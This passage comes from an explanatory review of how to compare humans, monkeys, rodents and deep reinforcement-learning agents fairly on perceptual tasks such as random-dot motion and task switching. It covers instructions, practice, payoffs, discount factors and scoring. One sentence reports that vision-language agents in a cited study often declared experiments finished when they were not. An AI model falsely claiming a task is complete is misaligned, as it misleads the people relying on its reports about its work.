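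The best evidence on the dot task comes from outside Psychlab. Wispinski and colleagues' agents learned it from reward without Britten's stages, but they had less to learn, because the simplest version had no gaze to control and no cross to find. They learned when to respond from a penalty of 0.1 for answering before or after the dots. After training, they failed to answer on only 0.35% of trials. Their success doesn't prove that UNREAL failed for lack of shaping, because the agents' networks and images also differed. Taking UNREAL through the four stages in Psychlab would test this directly. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or a later agent's results on multiple object tracking.

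### People without instructions

Testing people without instructions shows how much their performance depends on being told what to do. In *Sound symbolic congruency detection in humans but not in great apes*, Margiotoudi, Allritz and colleagues (2019) studied the human tendency to match certain nonsense words with shapes. Most people pair a word like "lolo" with a curved shape and a word like "kiki" with an angular one. On each trial, the subject heard a word and chose between a curved and an angular shape.

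The experimenters told 24 people to choose the picture "that matches the sound you hear", but they could not give this instruction to the six chimpanzees and two gorillas in the study. They gave the apes a piece of apple on a random half of the trials, whichever shape the apes chose, to avoid training them to prefer either answer. The apes therefore could not learn from instructions or rewards that they were supposed to match the shape to the sound.

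People made the expected match on 71% of trials and apes on 51%. The researchers recognised the problem and tested 31 more people, whose instructions ended at "Please choose one of the two pictures". These people made the expected match on only 59% of trials. The gap between people and apes shrank by more than half, from about 20 percentage points to about 9, when the experimenters removed six words from the instructions. This estimate is rough because the two human groups were different people and the second group did fewer trials.

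In the first group, four of the 24 people were no better than chance. In the second, 18 of 31 were above chance according to the paper's results section, but 18 of 31 were at chance according to its discussion. The share at chance therefore rose from 17% to either 42% or 58%. Margiotoudi and colleagues also report no significant difference between the two groups of people (p = 0.99). The groups averaged 71% and 59%, and an ordinary two-sided test would hardly give that p-value. A one-sided test for a difference in the opposite direction could, so the p-value is poor evidence that the instruction made no difference.

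Their main conclusion, that people match sounds to shapes spontaneously and apes do not, still has some support. As a group, the people who were not told to match scored above chance, and the apes did not. But someone who hears an odd word just before seeing two pictures in a psychology laboratory may well guess that the experimenter wants a match, and an ape is less likely to guess this.

Meier and Reinagel (2013), in *Rats and humans differ in processing collinear visual features*, trained rats and people in more similar ways. Both species reported whether a faint striped patch, the target, was present in the middle of a screen. On some trials, two more patches appeared beside it, and these flankers were collinear when their stripes lined up with the target's. Earlier studies had found that collinear flankers help people and hinder rats, but those experiments had differed in many ways,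 including how the subjects learned the task.

This time the experimenters told people only to seek the tones that followed correct answers, while the rats worked for water. Both species had to find out for themselves that the task was to detect the central patch, and which response meant "present". The species still differed. All four people in the analysis did better with collinear flankers than with other flankers, though the improvement was significant in only two of them. All seven rats did worse with collinear flankers, six of them significantly.

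Afterwards, three of the four people could explain what they had looked for. The fourth could not, and did not know whether they had improved during the session, but still scored above chance and benefited from collinear flankers as the others did. Although this is only one person, the result counts against the idea that the human effect came from a verbal understanding of the task. Another person never learned to do better than chance, and Meier and Reinagel left them out of the analysis.

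The two studies suggest that the effect of instructions depends on the question being studied. Being able to put the rule into words does not seem to affect whether people see a faint patch better with collinear flankers. In the sound-shape task, no answer was wrong, so the instruction largely defined what people were trying to do.

### Making the teaching more alike

Giving people no instructions makes their experiment more like one with monkeys or agents, but the experiment takes longer and some people never find the rule. If the experimenter excludes those people, as Meier and Reinagel did, the human average covers only people who found the rule. Including them makes it unclear whether low scores come from being unable to see the stimulus or from not knowing what to look for.

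Even without instructions, a person does not start from the same position as an untrained network. Bier and colleagues describe puzzles in which people look at 12 shapes and try to find the rule that separates those on the left from those on the right. More than 95% of their participants solved a puzzle whose rule was triangles versus circles, even though the images of circles had no simple visual features in common. Only 36% solved another, in which the shapes on one side all narrowed in the middle. Bier and colleagues think the first was easier because people already had the concepts, and often the words, for "triangle" and "circle". Similarly, a person who starts the dot task without instructions already has ideas to try, such as "left or right". Bier and colleagues therefore propose comparing which rules are harder for each kind of learner, rather than how many attempts each needs, but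 they had not yet run this comparison.

Experimenters could also take every subject through the same shaping stages. In Meier and Reinagel's study, the rats went through five stages over several weeks, while the people went straight to the final task. An early stage used a large target that covered the places where the flankers would later appear, so the rats might have learned to look there and kept doing so. Meier and Reinagel consider this unlikely, because the rats saw only hundreds of such trials and then tens of thousands in which the flankers were irrelevant. Taking people through the same stages would have tested this explanation.

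Shared stages also have drawbacks. In Britten's third stage, for example, the reward doesn't depend on the dots, so a subject could learn to ignore them just before they start to matter. A stage that helps a monkey may be useless to an agent, or even harmful, as UNREAL's rewards for looking at the cross were. Letting each subject practise a stage until it reaches the same accuracy may be fairer than giving every subject the same number of trials. If the aim is only to diagnose what an agent can do, there is little reason to withhold shaping that helps it.

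However a task is taught, the experimenter can check whether the teaching worked, but asking people to state the rule is not enough. Meier and Reinagel's fourth participant followed a rule without being able to state it. Conversely, Bier and colleagues point out that many people who can define an even number still sometimes call 798 odd. A questionnaire is still useful for finding misunderstandings. In the sound-shape study, it showed that one of the participants who performed at chance had very limited English, the language of the instructions.

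A better check, which works for every kind of subject, is to add very easy trials and some new trials on which the likely rules give different answers, like the last row of the first table. The experimenter should give no informative reward on the new trials, since a person or monkey could otherwise learn the rule from them. This risk doesn't arise for an agent if the experimenter first freezes its network's connections, as Wispinski and colleagues did after training. However, the test can distinguish only between rules that the experimenter has thought of.

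The experimenter can also give the agent verbal instructions. Vision-language agents, which use large networks trained on text and images, can read the same instruction screen as a person, but they may still not understand it. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave such agents online experiments with instructions and practice trials, and 191 of 400 sessions ended because the agent declared the experiment finished when it was not.

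Giving instructions also requires a different kind of agent. A vision-language agent has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which may include descriptions of the dot task and of how people perform it. If its accuracy rises with coherence as a person's does, that may be partly because of the text. Testing it therefore could not show what emerges from reward and noisy input alone, which is what Wispinski and colleagues asked. Compared with an agent trained only by reward, it is a better match for people who have read the same instructions but a worse match for a monkey that has learned the task through drink rewards.

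## Matching the amount of practice

Subjects in these comparisons can have vastly different amounts of practice. A person may practise for an hour and a monkey for several months. The later Psychlab agents trained for between 100 million and 10 billion steps, equivalent to between 19 days and five years of continuous play at 60 steps per second.

The overtraining that Leibo and colleagues warned about could make a difference between an expert and a beginner look like a difference between a monkey and a person.

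### What practice could change

Perceptual learning makes a subject better at picking up the relevant signal, which would raise k, the sensitivity to motion in the drift diffusion model. If practice doubled k and changed nothing else, the average observer from Palmer and colleagues' experiment would improve from 87% to 98% correct at 6.4% coherence, and the mean response time would fall from about 740 to 600 milliseconds. An experimenter who compared a monkey after this practice with a person before it could easily mistake the effect of practice for a difference between species. Practice can also change how urgently people decide, which would affect the bounds.

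A habit is a response that a situation triggers directly, without the subject working out what to do. *Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics* (2025) describes two macaques, both new to the task, that developed habits as they scanned a display for reward. Habits are a bigger problem for a comparison than sharper senses because they can replace the process the experimenter wants to study. In a task with 16 pictures and two rules, a beginner has to apply whichever rule is in force. After thousands of trials, a subject might remember the correct response to each of the 32 combinations instead of applying the rules. This is less likely in the dot task because the dots differ on every trial.

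Leibo and colleagues thought agents were closer to monkeys than to people in both respects, because most agents learn through small adjustments over a great many trials.

Unequal practice is still common in these comparisons. Wispinski and colleagues compared 13 people with 10 fully trained agents. The agents' accuracy followed a smooth psychometric function almost perfectly, while the people's was a little more scattered. The researchers attributed the agents' low variability to the lack of noise and delays in the simulation. Practice may have contributed too, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

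### Does practice explain why monkeys switch tasks so easily?

Task switching is the most direct test of whether overtraining explains a difference between monkeys and people. The subject sees a cue to judge either colour or orientation, and then sees a coloured line. People are usually slower and make more errors just after the task changes than when it repeats, a difference called the switch cost. The interference cost is the loss of speed or accuracy when the line's colour and orientation call for opposite responses.

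In *Executive control and task-switching in monkeys* (2003), Gijsbert Stoet and Lawrence Snyder trained macaques to switch between tasks. The monkeys had low switch costs and high interference costs, the reverse of the usual human pattern. But they had done about 100,000 trials, far more than people normally do, and perhaps people would also switch easily with that much practice.

In 2007 Stoet and Snyder tested this idea by giving four people at least 23,000 trials each. The two who were new to the task slowed by 135 and 75 milliseconds after a switch in their first block of trials. By their last 2,500 trials, they slowed by only 29 and 21 milliseconds, and much of this improvement came in about the first 1,200 trials. The other two participants, Stoet and Snyder themselves, ended up slowing by 113 and 24 milliseconds. Over the last 10,000 trials, the slowing did not decrease significantly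 further for any of the four.

Practice therefore removed about three quarters of the newcomers' switch cost. Berryhill and Hughes (2009), in *On the minimization of task switch costs following long-term training*, used a different training method and still found a cost of about 20 milliseconds. Comparing trained monkeys with people in their first session would greatly exaggerate the difference between the species, but this much practice can't explain a cost of zero. Stoet and Snyder conceded that a very slow decline might continue over hundreds of thousands of trials. They also had only four participants, all of whom knew the rules from the start.

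In *Does the Macaque Monkey Provide a Good Model*, Caselli and Chelazzi (2011) then questioned whether monkeys lacked a switch cost at all. They gave eight people and two macaques the same kind of task.

| | Eight people | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overall | 3.4% | 11.6% | 18.2% |
| Mean response time | 644 ms | 896 ms | 596 ms |
| Switch cost in errors (percentage points) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
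| Switch cost in response time | 29 ms | 16 ms | −0.2 ms (not significant) |
| Interference cost in errors (percentage points) | 2.6 | 18.5 | 27.3 |
| Interference cost in response time | 14 ms (not significant) | 109 ms | 57 ms |

Monkey 1 was slower and made more errors after a switch, but Monkey 2 only made more errors. Monkey 2 had the largest increase in errors, yet it would have seemed unaffected by switching if only response times had been measured. It was also the fastest and least accurate subject overall, so it may have been answering before it was ready.

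The monkeys also had much more practice than the people. The people had verbal instructions, one short practice block and a single session. The monkeys had several training sessions on each of four sets of stimuli before the experiment, which then ran for 82 sessions with Monkey 1 and 40 with Monkey 2. The people saw all 16 stimuli together, which Caselli and Chelazzi hoped would encourage them to use the rules, while each monkey session used only one of the four sets. The monkeys therefore had a better chance to memorise individual responses. This should have made switching easier for them, which makes their switch costs more striking.

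In *Rapid cognitive flexibility of rhesus macaques performing psychophysical task-switching*, Avdagic, Jensen and colleagues (2013) gave three macaques a different task, which was to touch several grey circles on a touchscreen in order. The monkeys had to order the circles by size if the background was red and by brightness if it was blue. After incremental training, they did 3,000 trials in which the circles varied in both size and brightness and the rule could change from one trial to the next. In the first 1,800 trials, two monkeys were 6 or 7% slower after a switch. In the remaining 1,200, one of these two was 6% faster after a switch, and the other two monkeys showed no significant effect. All three continued to make errors because of the property they were supposed to ignore.

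Avdagic and colleagues concluded that monkeys have no consistent switching delay, and they distrusted Caselli and Chelazzi's response times for two reasons. The monkeys might have had too little training, and the analysis used session averages, which a few very slow responses can distort. The second objection is not very strong, because slow responses would have had to fall mostly on switch trials, session after session, to produce Monkey 1's result.

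Avdagic and colleagues' own experiment could also have missed a small delay. Its effects of 6 or 7% were only modestly significant, and the delays after switches were smaller than that in Caselli and Chelazzi's human participants (about 4.5%) and in Monkey 1 (less than 2%). Avdagic and colleagues also did not compare error rates after switches and repeats, so their result is not evidence against a rise in errors like Monkey 2's.

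Avdagic and colleagues suggest that the important difference may be instructions, not practice. They cite an experiment by Gesine Dreisbach and colleagues in which people who knew the rules from the start had a lasting switch cost, while people who learned the responses only by doing the task had none. A third group had a switch cost only after learning the rules halfway through. But *Task-Switching in Pigeons* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites another experiment in which people had switch costs without explicitly understanding the rules.

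*Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* supports Stoet and Snyder's side. The subjects first learned a strategy and later could take a shortcut on some trials. People were less accurate when they returned to the learned strategy after using the shortcut, but neither kind of monkey was. No species slowed down. This switch is rather different from switching between colour and orientation, and Hazeltine (2024), in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?*, notes that researchers don't agree on what counts as a task switch.

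The evidence does not settle whether monkeys have a smaller switch cost than equally practised people. The difference in interference is much clearer, and long practice did not remove it. After more than 20,000 trials, interference added 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points to the error rates of Stoet and Snyder's four people, compared with 18.5 and 27.3 points for Caselli and Chelazzi's monkeys.

### Learning a new rule

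In other tasks, monkeys with more practice than people still do worse. *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys* (Goudar, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested four macaques and five people on a version of a card-sorting test. Each trial showed four objects, each with its own colour, shape and pattern. One of the 12 features, such as red, was the current target, and the subject had to discover it by choosing objects and seeing which choices were correct. Once the subject had shown it knew the target, the target changed without warning.

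Monkeys needed an average of 27.8 trials to learn a new rule, and people needed 6.0. Part of this gap came from the scoring, because a monkey had to make eight correct choices in a row, or 16 out of 20, while a person needed only five in a row or eight out of ten. When Goudar and colleagues corrected for this, the monkeys' average fell to 20.6 trials, still more than three times the human average. A simple program that kept choosing one feature until it failed, then picked another at random, needed 13.3 trials.

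The monkeys were well trained before the experiment and then completed between 224 and 1,305 rules each, while each person completed between 107 and 138. Lack of practice therefore can't explain why the monkeys were slower than people. They kept choosing the old target for longer after a change, responded less to negative feedback, and sometimes chose an object without the target even after they had found the rule. Still, monkeys and people used broadly similar strategies, testing a few features at a time and ruling some of them out.

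Instructions could again explain part of the difference. The people had read that there were 12 features, that one was correct and that it might change. Goudar and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys may have mistaken a change of rule for randomness in the rewards. According to *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, an animal can infer a new rule quickly only if it already knows which rules are possible and how often they change, so researchers usually study this ability in well-trained animals. Some of a monkey's practice thus teaches it what instructions tell a person. Cutting that practice to an hour would equalise the time spent on the task, but the monkey would not yet have learned what the task was.

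*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task. One of two options always brought a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped from time to time, so one missing reward showed that the subject should switch. The 32 people switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and the three macaques after 71%. A rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss best fitted the people's choices, while a reinforcement-learning model that gradually adjusts each option's value best fitted the monkeys' choices.

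In a second experiment, the better option paid off only 75% of the time, so a missing reward was ambiguous. This time, the gradual model best fitted people's choices too. So whether a subject appears to learn gradually can depend on the task as well as the species.

Each person in the first experiment did one session, while the monkeys did 207 between them. Sang and colleagues attribute the difference in behaviour to how the prefrontal cortex uses reward signals. They support this by showing that, among people with the same training, those whose choices were closer to optimal also had prefrontal activity that better predicted the optimal choice. This is useful evidence about people, but it doesn't rule out that training contributed to the difference between people and monkeys.

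Neither study tests perception directly. The rule in the dot task never changes, so a subject that is slow to infer new rules may take longer to train but still perform normally afterwards.

### Can a monkey stand in for an agent?

Some of this evidence supports Leibo and colleagues' analogy. Sang and colleagues' monkeys adjusted gradually even when a single trial gave them all the information they needed, and a model-free agent also learns through many small adjustments. The analogy is weaker for an agent like Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment.

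A shared training method gives subjects the same source of information about the task, but it does not ensure that they learn the same thing. Caselli and Chelazzi trained both of their monkeys in the same way, yet Monkey 1 was better at judging orientation and Monkey 2 at judging colour, and their mean response times differed by 300 milliseconds. An agent that matches one of these monkeys may therefore not match monkeys in general.

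A monkey is a better comparison than a newly instructed person for the effects of learning from reward over a long period, but it isn't a substitute for the agent in other respects. Once monkeys know a task, they learn new rules within tens of trials. An agent whose connections are frozen after training can do this only if its recurrent layer has learned to keep track of the rule.

### What an experimenter can do

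The most direct remedy is to train people for longer. A trial in Stoet and Snyder's human experiment took about 1.6 seconds, so 23,000 trials would take only roughly ten hours, without breaks. Berryhill and Hughes found no loss of fluent switching after 10 months without practice, so a laboratory could train a group once and test it again later. Longer training shows whether a difference remains after people have practised, and the course of their improvement shows whether more practice would be likely to matter. More practice can't undo the effect of instructions, though, and nobody can train a person for 10 billion steps. People willing to do tens of thousands of trials may also be unusual.

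Another option is to compare whole learning curves, which avoids choosing one arbitrary moment for the comparison. Stoet and Snyder's newcomers would have seemed very different from their monkeys in the first block and much less so after 15,000 trials, and only the curve shows both. However, there is no common unit of practice. An agent's practice can be counted in trials, steps or simulated hours, and who appears to learn faster depends on which is used. The order in which subjects master the conditions is easier to compare, for example whether they all learn strong motion before weak motion.

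An experimenter can also compare subjects at equal accuracy by saving copies of the agent during training and testing the one whose overall score matches the human score. In Caselli and Chelazzi's results, the least accurate subject also had the largest interference effect on errors, so some of the difference in interference may reflect how hard the task was for each subject. Matching accuracy would control for that. But two subjects can get the same score for different reasons, such as poor motion vision in one and lapses in the other. A half-trained agent may also still be changing rapidly, while the person's performance has settled.

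Testing subjects on new stimuli can show whether practice has produced a general skill or memorised responses. To prevent memorisation in their human experiment, Stoet and Snyder drew the lines from 46,200 combinations of colour and orientation. In the dot task the positions are always new, so a useful test would change something that stayed constant during training, such as the speed or size of the dots. If accuracy falls sharply, the subject had learned something narrower than judging motion. If accuracy stays high, practice may still have improved the subject's motion vision or changed its speed-accuracy trade-off, because those effects can carry over to new stimuli.

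All of these options require knowing how much practice each subject has had. Caselli and Chelazzi did not report how many trials their monkeys did, so Avdagic and colleagues could only speculate about whether training explained the disagreement. A study should report the number of trials and the time spent for every subject, including training before the main experiment. It should also report the number of steps for an agent.

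### A lifetime of seeing

Even a person who has never done the dot task has years of experience seeing motion. By age 25, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 146,000 hours. An agent that starts with random connections has no visual experience before training, and 100 million steps at 60 per second would give it about 460 hours. Some of that training must go into learning to see, so comparing all of it with the person's one hour of practice is misleading.

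Like humans, monkeys come to the laboratory with years of visual experience, and they have often taken part in other experiments. The monkeys in Avdagic and colleagues' study were 13 to 15 years old and already knew the touchscreen apparatus well.

One partial remedy is to train the agent's visual network on ordinary video first, then count only its later practice on the dot task. This would separate learning to see from learning the task, although the experimenter would still have to decide how much video to use and what kind. Human vision also depends on physical development. Leibo and colleagues note that a baby's acuity improves over the first year mainly because of changes outside the brain, including the movement of light-sensitive cone cells towards the fovea. To reproduce that improvement, the experimenter would have to change the agent's simulated eye, because more video would not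 be enough.

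## Matching what subjects gain by being fast or accurate

Two subjects who see the dots equally well and have had equal practice can still answer at different times, because they gain different things by waiting. A thirsty monkey gets juice only for correct answers, but the longer it looks at one display, the less time it has to earn more juice. Palmer and colleagues paid their observers a flat hourly wage and asked them only to be quick and accurate, so each observer had to judge how much accuracy to give up for speed. A deep RL agent is trained to maximize its discounted reward.

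In the drift diffusion model, these differences appear mainly in the distance between the bounds, which can vary within a species and even within one animal. Hanks and colleagues found that monkeys can change how much evidence they collect before they answer.

### Reward rate

The usual way to put speed and accuracy on one scale is the reward rate, the average number of rewards per second:

reward rate = P(correct) / (response time + interval between trials + P(error) × time-out)

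P(correct) and P(error) are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer, and the time-out is an extra wait after an error. The formula assumes every correct answer earns one reward and every error earns none.

Suppose a subject can either answer after 0.5 seconds and be right 75% of the time, or answer after 1 second and be right 90% of the time. There is 1 second between trials.

| Policy | Rewards per second, no time-out | Rewards per second, 3-second time-out |
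|---|---|---|
| Fast (75% correct at 0.5 s) | 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.50 | 0.75 / 2.25 = 0.33 |
| Careful (90% correct at 1.0 s) | 0.90 / 2.0 = 0.45 | 0.90 / 2.3 = 0.39 |

The fast policy earns more without a time-out, the two earn the same with a 1-second time-out, and the careful policy earns more with a 3-second one. A longer interval between trials also favors the careful policy. With no time-out and 3 seconds between trials, it earns 0.225 and the fast policy 0.214, because the extra half second of looking is a smaller part of each trial. So two laboratories could show the same monkey the same dots and get different speeds by using different waits.

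The formula suits a subject that works for a fixed time and wants as many rewards as possible. It suits a person less well if the session ends after a fixed number of trials, because hurrying then ends the session sooner but brings no extra rewards. *Of monkeys and men* (Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) discusses a human experiment that continued until the participant had given a set number of correct answers. That rule may have encouraged people to maximise their reward rate, because a higher rate meant an earlier finish.

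People may also dislike being wrong. Boehm and colleagues cite studies in which some participants, at least before they knew the task well, set their bounds farther apart than would maximise reward rate. They suggest that people might maximise a mixture of reward rate and accuracy. In the example without a time-out, someone who minds an error half as much as they value a correct answer gets 0.42 units of satisfaction per second from the fast policy and 0.43 from the careful one. The careful policy is therefore slightly better for this person, although it is too slow by the formula.

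### The discount factor as a cost of time

An agent's discount factor makes a delayed reward worth less, even if the experimenter sets no time-out. At 0.99 per step, a reward loses half its value in about 69 steps. That is 1.15 seconds if the simulation runs at 60 steps per second and 2.3 seconds if it runs at 30. Two agents with the same discount factor can therefore discount rewards at different rates when time is measured in seconds, in this case by a factor of two.

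Changing the number of steps per second can reverse which policy is better. Suppose an agent has the same two policies, a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode that ends after one trial. At 60 steps per second, the fast answer comes after 30 steps and is worth 0.75 × 0.99^30 = 0.55, while the careful one comes after 60 steps and is worth 0.90 × 0.99^60 = 0.49. At 30 steps per second, the delays are 15 and 30 steps, so the fast answer is worth 0.65 and the careful one 0.67. The careful policy is now better, although the dots, the reward and the discount factor are unchanged. To keep the discounting per second the same when each step becomes twice as long, the experimenter has to square the discount factor, which turns 0.99 into about 0.98.

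An agent whose episode ends with the trial also gains nothing by avoiding a time-out, because there is no later trial to delay. If an episode contains many trials, as in Psychlab, the time-out postpones later rewards, but a steep discount can make those rewards too small to matter. The next table gives the total discounted reward for an agent that repeats one policy indefinitely at 60 steps per second, with 1 second between trials.

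| Discount factor | Time-out | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 3 s | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | None | 8.45 | 7.49 |
| 0.999 | 3 s | 5.88 | 6.63 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward takes 11.5 seconds to lose half its value, and the agent should switch to the careful policy when the time-out is added. That policy then also has the higher reward rate according to the formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should stay fast. An experimenter who copied a monkey's time-out into the simulation but kept 0.99 would have matched the task's rules but not the monkey's incentive to be careful. If the agent then answered faster than the monkey, the discount factor alone could be the reason.

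### Why monkeys seemed more urgent than people

The payoffs can also affect how a subject's caution changes within a trial. The simple drift diffusion model keeps the bounds the same distance apart throughout. In an urgent subject, the bounds move closer together as the trial goes on, so the subject needs less evidence to decide the longer it has been looking.

Falling bounds can raise the reward rate when easy and hard trials are mixed. If the evidence is still balanced after two seconds, the motion is probably weak, and two more seconds may not help much. A guess is right half the time and starts the next trial, which may be easier. When every trial is equally hard, a long wait isn't a sign of a harder trial, and fixed bounds do best.

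The evidence that subjects adopt falling bounds for this reason is weaker than the theory. As Boehm and colleagues point out, most studies that explain urgency by reward rate did not vary the rewards. In one of them, people's pay did not depend on their performance. The gain over well-chosen fixed bounds may also be small, which would make it hard to discover by trial and error.

Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, compared fixed and falling bounds on nine datasets from people and monkeys doing three kinds of task. Overall, the data favoured fixed bounds. But Bornstein and Shvartsman (2015), in *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds*, pointed out that fixed bounds fitted most of the people better, while falling bounds fitted most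 of the monkeys better.

This difference between the species is suggestive, but it depends partly on technical choices. Both models in the original comparison let the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial. When Hawkins and colleagues removed this variation from the model with falling bounds, the monkeys divided evenly between the two models, and a smaller majority of people were better described by fixed bounds. Bornstein and Shvartsman add that the scoring method penalises every extra parameter equally, which may have favoured fixed bounds.

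Practice, rather than species, could explain why some subjects' bounds fall. Falling bounds fitted the data from Palmer and colleagues' human observers better than fixed bounds did, but fixed bounds fitted better when Hawkins and colleagues repeated the experiment. Palmer's observers had practised extensively beforehand, and Hawkins's had not. Bornstein and Shvartsman think that a subject may need long experience with feedback to find the best bounds, since there are so many possible settings. If so, giving a beginner and a trained monkey the same payoffs isn't enough, because the beginner has not yet learned which speed earns the most reward. Palmer's observers also show that urgency does not require juice, since they were paid the same whatever they did.

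The timing of rewards was another candidate. Boehm and colleagues report that falling bounds were more likely in experiments that imposed a delay between the start of the stimulus and the reward. Suppose that in the earlier example no trial can end until 1 second after the dots appear. The fast policy then takes as long as the careful one and earns 0.375 rewards per second, while the careful one earns 0.45. Looking at the dots for up to 1 second doesn't delay the reward, but looking longer does. A subject with this schedule has good reason to demand strong evidence early on and accept weaker evidence later, as falling bounds describe.

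Evans and Hawkins (2019), in *When humans behave like monkeys*, tested both explanations by giving people either extensive practice or time-based penalties, both common in monkey experiments. People in these conditions grew more urgent as decision time passed. Evans and Hawkins concluded that the earlier difference between the species disappears when the conditions match more closely.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished studies, which differ in many ways at once. It shows that people can adopt the supposedly monkey-like strategy and that ordinary features of monkey experiments are enough to produce it. Because either feature was enough in people, we can't tell which one led the monkeys to use the strategy in the earlier experiments. People and monkeys may still differ in other respects, such as their sensitivity to motion or their overall speed.

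Payoffs can also bias which answer a subject gives. *Dissociation between area TE and rhinal cortex in accuracy vs. speed* describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys sorted pictures into categories, and the answer "dog" offered a larger reward after a longer delay. After the researchers removed area TE, a region involved in recognising objects, the monkeys became less accurate and chose "dog" more often. The researchers took this as a preference for the larger reward when the visual evidence was unreliable. An agent that earned the same reward for both answers would have no such reason to favour one.

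### One game for rats, mice and people

Chakravarty and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species framework for investigating perceptual evidence accumulation*, tried to match the task from the start. They tested 21 rats, 95 mice and 18 people aged 11 to 17. Lights flashed on the left and right, up to ten times a second, with an 80% chance of flashing on one side and a 20% chance on the other. The subject had to choose the side with the higher chance. The flashes continued until the subject responded, so subjects who waited longer saw more evidence.

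Rats and mice answered by poking their noses into one of two ports. People played an online video game in which the flashes were alien spaceships and a correct choice destroyed an asteroid. An experimenter helped them set up the game by video call but did not tell them the rule, so all three species had to learn it from feedback.

| | People | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Minutes | 1 to 3 weeks | 4 to 5 weeks |
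| Average number of trials | 200 | About 4,100 | About 3,600 |
| Reward | Points | Sugar water | Sugar water |
| Wait after a correct answer | About 1 s | At least 3 s | At least 3 s |
| Wait after an error | About 3 s | At least 5 s | At least 5 s |
| Speed compared with the reward-maximising speed | Slower | Close to it | Faster |
| Bounds that fitted best | Fixed | Falling | Falling |

Chakravarty and colleagues concluded that all three species accumulated evidence. Within each species, slower responses were more accurate, up to a response time of 0.7 to 1 second, and the drift diffusion model fitted the data well. People were the most accurate and had the widest bounds, while mice were the least accurate and had the narrowest.

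The researchers simulated a perfect observer that counted every flash and chose the side with more. They tried different response times, allowing for each species' waits between trials, to find the one that earned the most rewards per second. Rats' response times were close to this optimum. People's response times were similar to the rats', so speed alone can't explain why people counted as too slow. People also had shorter waits between trials, and when waits are short, each extra moment of looking lowers the reward rate more.

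The rats' good result is also less certain than it appears, because the perfect observer spends its whole response time collecting evidence, whereas a rat spends some of it moving to a port. Rats had the longest non-decision time of the three species. A rat whose total response time matches the simulation may therefore have watched the flashes for less time than is optimal in the simulation.

The study also confounds practice with species, because the rodents trained for weeks and showed falling bounds, while the people had only minutes of training and showed no such fall. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute the falling bounds to internal time pressure in rodents. Given Evans and Hawkins' results, one would want to see people play this game for several thousand trials before accepting that explanation.

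Three reviewers for the journal eLife, which published their comments with the unrevised paper, raised further objections to Chakravarty and colleagues' conclusions:

- Rodents had to move their whole bodies from one port to another, while people only clicked a mouse. The distance between ports, relative to body size, could explain some of the difference between rats and mice.
- There was only one level of difficulty, and 80:20 may have been much harder for one species than for another.
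- Rats took a long time to start each trial, which is hard to square with the idea that they were maximising their reward rate.
- A good fit to the drift diffusion model does not prove that a subject accumulates evidence, and the researchers did not test models without accumulation. In its basic form, the model does not even predict the rise in accuracy with response time that they offered as evidence.
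- Mice seemed to ignore the flashes on some trials. On the trials where they paid attention, they may have been more like rats and people.

The rewards were not equivalent either, as Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge. The rats were on restricted food and the mice on restricted water, while the people played at home for points. The sessions also differed in length, which could have affected motivation. The mice's speed and accuracy changed over an hour, while the rats' stayed steady for two hours.

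The shared task is still useful. Because the flashes and the teaching method were so similar, the remaining differences are few enough to list and test one at a time. But the data don't yet support ranking the three species by how sensibly they trade speed for accuracy.

### Choosing the payoffs

An experimenter can bring a person's incentives closer to a monkey's by fixing the length of the session, paying for each correct answer and using the same intervals and time-outs. The instructions should state the goal, for example "Earn as many points as you can in the next ten minutes", instead of asking for speed and accuracy without saying how much each is worth. Even with these changes, a few cents for a person can't be made equivalent to a drink for a thirsty monkey.

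For this reason it is often better to vary the payoffs than to try to match them once. If every subject does the task with both a short and a long time-out after errors, the experimenter can check whether each becomes slower and more accurate when the time-out is longer. This comparison doesn't require measuring different subjects' rewards on a common scale. It also shows how accurate each subject is at several speeds, so the experimenter doesn't have to compare a careful person with a hasty agent at one arbitrary point. However, subjects need enough practice with each schedule to learn what earns the most reward, and this takes longer when they can't be told.

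Experimenters can also vary an agent's discount factor, as Wispinski and colleagues did. A paper should report the discount factor together with the number of steps per second, or state how many seconds it takes for a reward to lose half its value. There is no obviously correct way to set the discount factor from measurements of a monkey, so a result that holds across a wide range of discount factors is more convincing than one that appears only at a value chosen to match the monkey's speed.

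The right payoffs also depend on the aim. To diagnose what an agent can see, it makes sense to keep the penalty for waiting small, since an agent that answers early might have done better with more time. Ranking subjects requires a scoring rule that sets the value of speed in advance and that every subject has had the chance to learn. If the agent is to serve as a model of a monkey, its simulated trials should include the monkey's intervals, time-outs and reward delays, and its episodes should contain enough trials for those waits to affect its reward.

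## Comparing accuracy by thresholds, lapses and error patterns

Once every subject has done the task, the experimenter has to summarise thousands of answers in a way that means the same thing for a person, a monkey and an agent. AI researchers often use a human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and human play at 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent's reward − random reward) / (human's reward − random reward)

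This score can make guessing look like half of human ability. For example, Faulkner and colleagues' change-detection agent with only a recurrent layer scores 55%, although it had probably learned only to complete the trials and guess.

Mean reward also mixes accuracy with speed. In a three-minute Psychlab episode, a subject that takes 2 seconds per trial and is right 90% of the time earns 81 points, while one that takes 1.5 seconds and is right 75% of the time earns 90.

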